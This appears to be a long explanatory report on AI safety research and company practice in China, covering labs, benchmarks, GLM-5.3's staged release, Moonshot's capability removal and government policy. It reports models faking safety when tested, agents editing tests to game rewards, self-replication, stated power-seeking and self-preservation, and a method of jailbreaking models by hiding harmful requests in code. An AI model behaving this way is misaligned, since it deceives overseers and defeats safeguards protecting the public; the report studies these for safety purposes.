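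The experiment is less alarming than its title, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. The models followed instructions on a machine where they could reach their own files, and a competent system administrator could do the same. The result shows that the models can copy themselves, but it is not evidence that they want to escape. The phrase "red line" recalls the statement that scientists had signed in Beijing nine months earlier, which listed self-replication first. Pan and colleagues may have taken the idea from that statement or from the Western companies whose test methods they followed.

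In 2025 members of the same group published *Evaluation Faking*, which found that some models behave more safely when they recognize that they are being tested. Larger models did this more, as did models with a memory of earlier exchanges. Labenz noticed the similarity to research at Anthropic. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for everyone who relies on benchmarks, including most of the laboratories in the table.

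BAAI has contributed more as a host than as a research group. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it a key convener for technical AI work in Beijing. In May 2026 it released FlagSafe, a safety platform with tools for attacking models, defending them and examining their internals. The platform's partners include Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two other Beijing universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). Through such projects, ideas from the dialogues could reach researchers who have never met a Western effective altruist.

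Zeng Yi's ties to Cambridge predate the institute he now runs. In 2020 he and a colleague wrote a paper on cooperation in AI ethics with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and other Cambridge researchers. They argued that mistrust and misunderstanding between cultures were a bigger obstacle than real disagreement over values, and that countries could agree on practical rules without first agreeing on the reasons for them. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose co-founders include the EA donor Jaan Tallinn. This early partner tie concerned governance and brought no known grant for technical research in Beijing.

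Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the Beijing city government had set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in September 2024. Zeng is dean of the laboratory, called the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Shanghai's government had created a similar body two months earlier, but no further news of it had appeared by the end of the year. Zeng and his colleagues at Beijing-AISI have published defenses against jailbreaks, a large comparison of attack methods, and the audit tool for the OpenClaw agent. Zeng has warned about superintelligence for years, but much of the institute's technical work addresses the more everyday problem of users persuading models to ignore their safeguards.

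### Two universities without known contacts

Tianjin University is the most interesting of the institutions that EA-linked organizations had not reached, because its language-processing group took up the stranger parts of AI safety early. The group's survey of alignment appeared a month before Peking University's and had no Concordia co-authors. It covers "inner alignment", the worry that a model trained on the right goal may pursue a different one. The term came from the EA-linked research community in 2019.

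The group's OpenEval benchmark, from early 2024, tests Chinese models for "power-seeking", "self-awareness", "reward myopia" (a preference for quick rewards over larger, later ones) and willingness to cooperate with other AIs. These categories closely match a set of tests that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. A few months later, the group tested a range of Chinese models on nearly 15,000 questions about dangerous goals and reported that larger models leaned slightly more toward power-seeking and self-preservation. Such tests record a model's stated choices, which may differ from its behavior. Still, hardly anyone else in China was testing Chinese models for these traits at the time, and the Tianjin researchers seem to have got the idea from their reading.

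Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University created R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can tell from a record of an AI agent's actions, for instance with somebody's email or files, whether those actions were safe. A professor from the university's AI security lab also joined a mostly Western team that studied what could go wrong when agents run scientific experiments.

The university's work is less clearly independent of the dialogues than Tianjin's. The university shares staff, students and projects with Shanghai AI Laboratory, so people there could easily have heard about the dialogues from colleagues at the laboratory. But its agent research dates from early 2024, before the laboratory had any known contact.

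### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's 2026 count. It builds its own large models and also tests models built by others. It has worked more closely with Concordia publicly than any other Chinese institution has.

Its early benchmarks mixed frontier safety with content safety. FLAMES, from November 2023, tests whether models stay harmless under hostile questioning in Chinese and whether they respect Chinese values such as harmony. SALAD-Bench, from February 2024, is much broader, with about 21,000 questions in 66 narrow categories and at least 200 questions in each. The categories include biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, writing malware, managing critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation. The researchers rewrote some of the questions with known jailbreak methods to make the test harder. They also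 trained a separate model to judge whether answers were safe, because there were too many answers for people to read.

Tests like SALAD-Bench measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it could fulfil them. A capable model that declines to give a recipe for a toxin passes, even though it would be far more dangerous if someone removed its safeguards than a weak model that fails by offering a useless recipe.

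In March 2024 researchers from the laboratory showed that they could bypass such refusals by rewriting harmful requests as programming tasks. They placed the dangerous instruction as data inside code that the model had to complete. The method got past the safeguards of every model they tested more than 80% of the time, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety training had taught the models to recognize harmful requests in ordinary sentences, but that ability didn't carry over to code.

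In July 2024 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, gave a speech at the World AI Conference on what he called the 45-degree law, under which each gain in AI capability should come with an equal gain in safety. The name refers to the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety. There are no units for measuring such gains, but the law became a popular slogan, probably in part because developers could follow it by doing more on safety without slowing down.

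All of this came before the laboratory's first known EA-linked contact, when two of its researchers signed the Venice statement in September 2024. The framework it wrote with Concordia came ten months after that. Published in July 2025 as the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, it tells a developer how to identify severe risks, measure them and decide what to do. For each risk it uses two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a level of risk that nobody should accept. They divide models into three zones:

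- green, where the developer may release the model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it
- yellow, where the developer should strengthen its safeguards and release the model only under controlled conditions
- red, where the developer should suspend development, deployment or both

The two lines look much like the Venice statement's combination of red lines and early-warning thresholds. Concordia's staff and two of the laboratory's researchers knew that statement well. But frontier safety policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a similar structure by then, so the laboratory could have taken it from several sources.

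The framework is voluntary, and the hard decisions are about exactly where a developer sets the thresholds. A developer that finds its model in the yellow zone has a motive to reconsider the test. The same is true of the Western policies. Still, it was new for a state-backed Chinese institution to state in writing that some results should stop development.

The same month, the laboratory used the framework to assess around 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of about 100 pages. The report covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, unsupervised AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. All were in the green zone for cyberattacks and unsupervised AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models were in it for self-replication or scheming. For biology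 and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, since "could not rule out" partly reflects how hard the question is to answer. A model may answer textbook questions about viruses better than a graduate student and still be little use to somebody with no laboratory skills. Answering the question requires weapons specialists and slow, expensive trials with people. The green rating for cyberattacks is also out of date. It applied to the models of mid-2025, and by spring 2026 the scientists in London were warning that the newest models could break into every major operating system.

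Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the assessment's areas of concern and results resembled those of Western researchers. The similarity is good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists now agree about which dangers to test for, but it can't show who persuaded whom.

The laboratory's record suggests that the movement had a modest influence on its work. The laboratory was testing models for help with weapons and cyberattacks before it had any known contact with anyone from the movement. It later added thresholds with consequences, along with tests for deception, self-replication and other ways of escaping control. Concordia probably helped with the thresholds. The tests are harder to credit to Concordia, because Fudan had published on self-replication half a year earlier and Western papers on scheming were easy to find.

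Zhou has continued in this direction. In September 2025 he was the last author, usually the senior one, of *R²AI*, a paper on AI systems that improve their defenses as they become more capable. *R²AI* opens by citing Guaranteed Safe AI, a Western research agenda. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who convened the dialogues, helped write it.

### How much of it concerns loss of control

Only a minority of the Chinese research that Concordia counts deals directly with AI escaping human control. Alignment was the most popular category in its 2024 report, but Concordia used the word broadly. The report describes about two dozen notable papers, and on a rough reading only two of them address loss of control directly: Tianjin's test for power-seeking, and Yang's work on correcting a strong model with a weak one. The alignment papers also include methods for making a model forget dangerous or private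 information and a study of whether values carry over from one language to another. Elsewhere the report covers image attacks on chatbots, hidden backdoors, watermarks and deepfake detection. All of this work is useful, and much of it would be worth doing even without concerns about superintelligence.

In autumn 2023, Concordia's first survey described Chinese safety evaluations that did not focus on dangerous capabilities, according to the executive summary a reader copied into *new report on the state of ai safety in china* (2023). Half a year later, in 2024, SALAD-Bench and OpenEval did focus on them, at least nominally.

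The balance seems to have moved further since then. The newsletter AI Safety in China (2025) reported on papers from early 2025 about superalignment, the problem of keeping AI aligned once it is much more capable than people. Later that year, it covered attempts to quantify the risk of AI agents copying themselves.

The Chinese papers Labenz listed on Cognitive Revolution include the Fudan papers, *R²AI*, a benchmark for deception, and a March 2026 paper on the "moral indifference" of language models. That paper starts from the concern that a model may comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned. At an event in Shanghai, Labenz also saw a slide about confining dangerous knowledge to particular parts of a model so that a developer could switch those parts off. It reminded him of work that Anthropic and another American company had published that same month. The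 Chinese work doesn't seem to be online, so people who weren't at the event can't tell how well the method works.

Labenz picked these papers because they would look familiar to an American audience. Two others on his list, about attacks on robots and how to resist them, are ordinary robustness research. He described Chinese researchers in general as less speculative than American ones and more concerned with reliability and the protection of minors. He asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues at lunch compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The professor said they didn't, and seemed surprised that Americans did.

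Interpretability was the smallest category in 2024, partly because much of the Chinese work used models too small for Concordia to count. In one exception, Peking University researchers used a language model's internal activity to determine which beliefs it attributed to different characters in a story. By 2026 there was clearly more interpretability work, including a method for locating the circuits that make a model refuse requests.

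Chinese AI companies have a more immediate use for jailbreak and robustness research than for research on loss of control. A company that must keep its chatbot within political limits needs to know how users get around them, and a jailbreak study helps with this even if it tests a different forbidden subject. No regulator requires a company to find out whether its model would resist being switched off. Much of the growth in Concordia's count could therefore have come from ordinary commercial and official demand.

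### Who pays for the research

Nobody has published a total for spending on AI safety research in China. Twenty of the 28 key groups are at universities, so most of the money presumably comes from salaries, government research grants and contracts with companies, the usual sources for Chinese academics. Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and Beijing-AISI have state backing. None of the institutions in the table is known to have received an EA grant for technical research.

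Independent researchers are much worse off. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, discussed by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that they had "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. He argued that China's rules for nonprofits push safety work into established institutions, and that safety companies depend on finding customers. Chinese social organizations and Red Cross bodies received about 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, more than three-quarters of it from companies, and 14.6 billion yuan of the total went to scientific research. It is unknown how much of that reached anyone working on AI safety, but Corvino's account suggests very little did.

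Reliance on universities affects what people study. Chinese doctoral students lack the private patrons who backed unpopular ideas in the West, so they need a supervisor, publications and eventually a job in a department. This makes a new jailbreak with a clear success rate a safer choice of topic than a long argument about future AI systems. But professors can train many more students than a small nonprofit can. Labenz thought that Chinese universities had taken up AI safety faster than American ones, and the rise in papers is at least consistent with that.

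Tsinghua's new hub may not follow the usual funding pattern. Labenz heard at the opening that the money came from neither the government nor the university. He guessed that it was philanthropic, but didn't find out who had given it. If the donor is Chinese, the country has begun to produce the kind of patron he thought it lacked. If the donor has ties to effective altruism, this would be the first known case of the movement's money funding a safety institute inside a Chinese university.

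## Safety work at Chinese AI companies

University researchers can show that a model will copy itself, or that it behaves better when it recognizes a test, but only its developer decides whether to release it. The EA explanation is mainly about developers' release decisions.

Eight developers build most of the leading Chinese models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) are young companies whose main business is AI. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are internet companies that also build models. None of the eight appears to have published a safety framework like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out in advance what the developer will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. But in 2026 Zhipu briefly withheld a model's weights for safety reasons, and Moonshot reduced a model's ability to attack computers.

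### Two sets of promises

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. If they couldn't, they would not develop or release the model. They also promised to publish frameworks describing these measures before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

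METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists four companies that joined later, including the Chinese startups MiniMax and 01.AI. It also lists twelve companies that had published a policy by 2025. None of the twelve was Chinese, so Zhipu missed the deadline it had agreed to.

The twelve companies that had published such a policy included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, neither of which has a well-known connection to effective altruism. This counts against the EA explanation, because it suggests that a company can write a policy without an EA-funded research community around it. The companies could copy the format from Anthropic and OpenAI, but so could Zhipu, which had signed the same text as Naver. A published policy may also have little effect on what a company does.

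The second set of promises came from within China. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published its AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies endorsed them, according to a Concordia newsletter that Longterm Wiki reproduces, and they included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu. The signatories promised to:

- give a team or department responsibility for safety
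- test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would
- protect their data and computing infrastructure
- be open about what their models can do and where they fail
- support research on frontier safety

These promises cover more companies than the Seoul commitments but require much less of them. They set no thresholds and specify no circumstances in which a company must hold back a model. A company could keep nearly all of them by running a good content filter and funding a professor's research.

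Still, the commitments gave China something to cite abroad. China Daily reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report mentions the 17 companies' commitments alongside the government's safety framework. Concordia already had a seat on the alliance's safety committee when the companies signed, so someone with EA ties could have influenced the text. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, had a much bigger role in organizing company commitments and had its own reasons for wanting them.

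### What the companies test for

Chinese developers test models before release, partly because regulators require it for many public services. These tests mostly serve a different purpose from the tests EA donors care about. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes a November 2025 CAICT report, which found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods, but foreign ones emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mainly check whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

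The safety work that DeepSeek and Alibaba published in September 2025 is closer to content safety than to frontier safety. In its *Nature* paper on the R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek reported safety tests and rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tests mostly checked for harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks, and did not examine how much R1 could help someone build a weapon. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a free family of models that screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful material, including violence, self-harm and politically sensitive topics.

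CAICT and the payments company Ant Group jointly tested R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. They found that 6% of this reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Western safety researchers also read models' reasoning, but usually to look for signs that a model is deceiving its developer.

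CAICT has published a closer look at hacking risks than the companies have. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 open coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It placed one model in its safest category and rated three low risk, nine medium and two high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

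These numbers describe models from mid-2025, which were far less capable than models a year later. They are useful mainly because a state-affiliated body named Chinese companies and found their safeguards weak, a year before Zhipu and Moonshot restricted anything. Concordia AI reported in February 2026 that CAICT had since added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark. ChinAI describes the 2026 evaluations as open for companies to register, so participation may show how many developers want to know how their models perform.

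### A department at ByteDance and cheating agents at DeepSeek

Little is known about who works on safety at these companies. None of the eight seems to have said how many of its employees work on frontier risks. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) was therefore somewhat notable for describing a new unit at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The unit reportedly has the same rank as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Seed, which builds ByteDance's models.

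What is known about the department is less impressive than its rank. It grew out of a data team from 2023, and most of its known work is finding, cleaning, generating and grading training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, has a background in content safety, having overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Good control over training data could help with frontier safety, for example by keeping instructions for making pathogens out of a model. Nothing in the report indicates that ByteDance set up the department for that purpose, and the company already had reason to want better data without outside persuasion.

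DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is closer to what alignment researchers study. Companies train agents by giving them tasks, scoring the results and reinforcing whatever earned a high score. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests may learn to fix the program, but it may also learn to edit the tests, which earns the same score and is often easier. If a developer doesn't notice, training will make the cheating more common.

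DeepSeek has taken reward hacking seriously since at least January 2025. Its first R1 paper explained that it scored answers with simple rules where it could, because the model might game a neural network judge during large-scale training. Reward hacking is harder to prevent in agents than in a model that answers mathematics questions, since agents can change files and run commands. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported on how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking in agents.

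Alignment researchers worry about reward hacking because a much more capable system might pursue its score in ways that people can't detect or stop. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to prevent it, because customers don't want to pay for a coding agent that fakes its results. Any company that trains agents would work on reward hacking, with or without effective altruism, and this work also helps with frontier safety.

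### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu unveiled GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 and presented it as a model for cyber defence. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which is closer to real attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's result.

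Zhipu also tried the model on real software with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security companies and laboratories, including Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 projects and rated more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk. This was a test for a dangerous capability in that it showed what the model could do to other people's software, though Zhipu had an obvious interest in advertising the result.

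凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026) ("Zhipu's GLM-5.3 goes live") reported that the model became available through Zhipu's own service on 19 August, and that the company would publish the weights on the Friday of the following week. It also reported Zhipu's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that most of its improvement came from further training. This matters for any future safety policy because a developer can more than double a model's score on attacks without building a new base model, and a company that tested only its new base models would miss the increase.

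*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing open weights. The article also reports that Zhipu had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

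Screening and monitoring protect the public only while Zhipu runs the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave both out, and then the model's training is the only protection left. The delay in releasing the weights was therefore important, because all of the protections worked during that period. The planned release was less than two weeks after the announcement, which left little time to repair a thousand serious flaws in other people's software.

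Anthropic then tested the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The paper concluded that Zhipu had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", but acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the model.

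Anthropic competes with Zhipu and would like customers and governments to think that open Chinese models are dangerous, so it isn't a neutral source. Its claims about the model's abilities have outside support, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found in its own assessment, published twelve days earlier, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The bypass rates are Anthropic's own, but they are at least plausible, since CAICT had found weak refusals in older Zhipu models.

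Anthropic had faced a similar choice in April and gave its first model with these abilities only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to the company. Zhipu's release followed the same idea on a smaller scale. It seems to be a weak safety measure, but also a real change in what a Chinese company thinks it has to justify.

### Moonshot makes a model worse on purpose

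Baptista (2026) reported on 24 October, in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

Removing an ability differs from training a model to refuse, and the difference matters for open models because someone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, and it still has the ability to carry out the attack. If the developer has removed some of the knowledge or skill, an attacker has to restore it, which takes data and expertise. How much harder this makes an attack depends on how thoroughly Moonshot removed the ability. The removal also makes the model less useful for defense, because finding flaws to exploit takes nearly the same skill as finding flaws to fix.

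The most obvious reason both companies acted within about ten weeks is that their models had become good at hacking. The London dialogue had also called for such action in April 2026, but that same month Anthropic had held back a model because of its hacking ability, with far more publicity.

Pressure from Beijing is another possibility, although company leaders told Graylin and colleagues in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models. But public reports at the time said that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. A developer that wants to keep publishing weights might accept some limits voluntarily in the hope of avoiding stricter ones imposed by the government. Neither company is known to have given this as a reason.

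### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform lets users compare these companies with each other and with Western ones. Concordia launched it in late 2025 because one-off evaluations can't show whether models are getting safer or more dangerous. It covers models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

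For each kind of risk, the platform gives a model a Risk Index that combines what the model can do with how safely it behaves. The real calculation is more involved, but if the index were just an ability score multiplied by the share of harmful requests the model complied with, a strong model with an ability score of 80 that complied 10% of the time would score 8. A weaker model with an ability score of 40 that complied half the time would score 20. This is how a very capable model can look safer than a mediocre one.

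*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents the first results, reports that the GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four areas. Over the previous year, the highest index yet reached by any model had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

Those percentages sound worse than they are because a running record can only rise or stay where it is. A single careless release would push it up even if every other developer improved. The trends for individual companies are more informative. Risk from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models spiked early and then declined, including in cyber offence. None of the three companies has a known EA-linked contact, so they either improved their safeguards without one or had undisclosed help.

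The results in 2026 were more mixed. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect if companies respond to embarrassment and regulation, because a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent causes a scandal, while the public has so far usually not reacted to one that would resist being switched off. Many EA donors would have preferred the progress to be on loss of control instead.

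In August, Concordia reported a severalfold rise in the indices, with several models crossing a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from changes to the tests, since Concordia had released a second version of the platform on 19 July. Much of it is probably real, though, given what GLM-5.3 could do that month. If so, the safeguards that were reported as better in May were not improving as fast as the models' abilities. An index that multiplies the two would then rise despite the better safeguards, since a model that refuses twice as often can still be more dangerous if it has become several times better at hacking.

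Since Concordia may be rating its own clients, it helps that readers can check its results against those of people who have none.

### Grades from abroad

The best-known outside rating is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. A panel of experts grades each company on its risk assessments, safety framework and planning for existential risks, among other things. In the summer of 2025, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and DeepSeek both received an F. In the December edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), both rose to a D, and Alibaba, newly included, received a D-minus. The institute noted that Zhipu had shared more about its evaluations than before.

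Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C-plus, and Google DeepMind received a C, but two other American companies, Meta and xAI, received a D, the same as Zhipu and DeepSeek. These grades support Nathan Labenz's view that a few American companies account for most of the gap between the countries. It is less clear whether they support the EA explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest historical ties to EA, but xAI had Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as an adviser, and his advice doesn't seem to have raised its grade above Zhipu's.

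Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute, its president Max Tegmark spoke in Concordia's first lecture series, and it has campaigned for a pause in building the most powerful AI. These ties and its campaigning don't make the grades wrong, but the institute grades companies on what it thinks a responsible company should do, such as publishing a plan for controlling superintelligence. The grades also depend heavily on disclosure, so a Chinese company that runs good tests but reports the results only to its regulator would get a bad grade.

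By July 2026, Western AI companies were publishing safety frameworks partly because of the law. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but added that these frameworks "have weak teeth". A visible difference between Western and Chinese companies therefore comes partly from what their governments require. Effective altruism had no obvious role in Meta's fuller framework, for example, which the company wrote with a legal deadline approaching.

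Foreign testers can also examine Chinese models without permission, because the weights are free to download. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute found that a user could get around DeepSeek's safeguards against hacking just by asking again, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. *Security Stress Test*, from the EA-funded FAR.AI, similarly calls DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards brittle. The paper adds that a developer can't repair an open model after release, so one person who shares a working jailbreak makes it permanently available to everyone.

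FAR.AI, an EA-linked organization, has studied DeepSeek's product closely and published advice on it, but there is no sign that DeepSeek asked for the work or replied. If DeepSeek's next model resists the same attacks, FAR.AI might deserve some of the credit, but an engineer who had read the British result could have made the same fix.

### "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI"

On 13 September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published a personal blog post about living with AI that surpasses people. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how the post went viral.

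Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI calculations run fast on a chip. He expected AI to equal him at this within six months to a year. He thought AI might then make everyone much better off, or a few technology companies might keep the best AI for themselves, an outcome he named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent that. He wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said he stayed at DeepSeek because it makes powerful AI cheap and open.

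Chinese media covered the post sympathetically, and commenters on two popular Chinese sites overwhelmingly took Liu's side. Some called Amodei's warnings about AI alarmist. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to take it down.

Zhang traces the earnestness of American talk about AI first to effective altruism. She argues that many Chinese technologists now see this talk as hostility to China, though until recently they thought they shared their American counterparts' hopes and business sense. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI simply because he prefers democracy, but the attendee found this too simple to believe.

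Others expressed this distrust before Liu did. In early 2026, after Anthropic accused Chinese companies of "distillation" (training a model on the output of someone else's), Chinese commentators read the accusation as lobbying. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports one theory that Anthropic had timed the accusation to help in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had also said that it could identify individual researchers at Chinese labs from their usage records, which several commentators thought was the best possible advertisement for open models.

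By September, governments had joined the argument. When American AI executives called for slowing down, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

Yet Liu clearly believes in human-level AI, although several American experts long insisted that Chinese laboratories didn't really do so, as Thompson (2026) notes in *How China Thinks About AI*. He justifies continuing his work as people at American companies often do, by saying that others would build the technology anyway if he stopped. He disagrees with the Americans about who should have it. Concentrated power is also a catastrophe, and many effective altruists worry about it.

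The disagreement has practical consequences because Liu's remedy is open release, which makes safeguards easy to remove. Someone who thinks closed American AI is the greater danger will see a delay in publishing weights as harmful to the world. They may find it easier to accept Moonshot's approach of weakening one dangerous ability and still publishing the model than Anthropic's approach of withholding the model.

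One blog post and its comments are weak evidence about eight companies. Social media commenters aren't a representative sample of AI engineers, and people who agreed with Anthropic had good reasons to keep quiet that week. Zhipu's chief scientist and DeepSeek's chief executive had recently stressed safety evaluation in public. DeepSeek's work on AI agents that cheat suggests that a company can distrust American talk about AI safety and still do some of the same research.

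### Contact and practice, company by company

The table lists each company's known contact with EA-linked organizations and its most notable steps on safety. It leaves out tests by outsiders, which the companies did not choose.

| Company | Known EA-linked contact | Notable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Chief executive signed the Beijing statement, March 2024; chief scientist signed the Venice statement, September 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024; staged release of GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
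| ByteDance | A researcher signed the extinction statement, May 2023; head of research signed the Beijing statement, March 2024 | Data and safety department, reported August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None known | Alliance commitments, December 2024; published safety tests of R1, September 2025; work on reward hacking, 2026 |
| Alibaba | None known | Alliance commitments, December 2024; Qwen3Guard, September 2025 |
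| Moonshot | None known | Reduced cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 |
| MiniMax | None known | Joined the Seoul commitments after the summit |
| Tencent | None known | Alliance commitments, December 2024; its security lab helped test GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| Baidu | None known | Alliance commitments, December 2024 |

Zhipu still fits the EA explanation best, as it is also the first Chinese developer known to have delayed releasing open weights for safety reasons. But in the more than two years between the Seoul summit and that delay, it apparently did not publish the framework it had promised. The people from Zhipu who signed the dialogues' statements had endorsed compulsory registration, audits and safety cases, whereas the company only delayed the release by a few days.

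ByteDance had contact at about the same time, but with far fewer visible results. MiniMax and Moonshot had no known contact, yet they did more on frontier risk than ByteDance if a signature and a weakened model count for more than a department that mostly handles data. Moonshot's step was arguably also bolder than Zhipu's, because Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability to find flaws, while Zhipu trained a model to excel at finding them and then managed its release.

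"None known" is a weak entry, however, because any of those six companies could be one of Concordia's unnamed clients. If Moonshot were one, the table would change considerably. Concordia could settle this by publishing a dated list of its clients, even if it kept its advice to them private.

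## Chinese government policy and the national safety network

In September 2024, the Chinese government published its first explicit scenario of AI escaping human control, almost two years before Zhipu delayed releasing a model's weights for safety reasons. Officials have since given this warning more often and in stronger terms, but have been slower to impose requirements on the companies that build the models.

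The 2025 study of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) by Singer and colleagues gives the fullest account of how concern about AI safety passed from scientists to the state. It draws on Chinese documents that anyone can check and on dozens of interviews. The interviews are harder to assess because the interviewees probably include people who built the association, and they may remember their own part as larger than it was.

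### From content rules to Bletchley Park

For several years the government's AI rules dealt with problems other than extinction risk. The government regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, and its 2023 rules on generative AI were mainly about content safety. Officials softened a stricter draft of the 2023 rules because they wanted economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The final version gave development and safety equal weight. Chinese scientists began signing statements about extinction risk from AI as officials were softening these rules.

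In November 2023 Britain held an AI summit at Bletchley Park and, controversially, invited China. China joined the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries in signing a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced the first government AI safety institutes at the summit. Singer and colleagues trace China's institute back to this meeting, since it gave Chinese experts with foreign contacts a model to copy. Beijing already wanted a say in how AI is governed, and had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks before the summit.

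Britain also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. Zeng Yi sat on its expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia was on the writing team. Zeng and Zhang had both signed the extinction statement and the first IDAIS statement in 2023. The British organizers may have found them through the networks behind those statements. It is about as likely that each group independently looked for prominent Chinese scientists worried about AI and chose the same few people.

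### The race to be China's institute

In June 2024, BAAI's annual conference in Beijing included a panel on AI safety with Chinese and Western speakers. Max Tegmark's comments prompted several Chinese panelists to say they would welcome a Chinese safety institute. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might set one up. Tegmark had lectured for Concordia, so someone with EA ties helped get the idea discussed in public. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month and must have been planning it already, so Tegmark probably didn't originate the idea.

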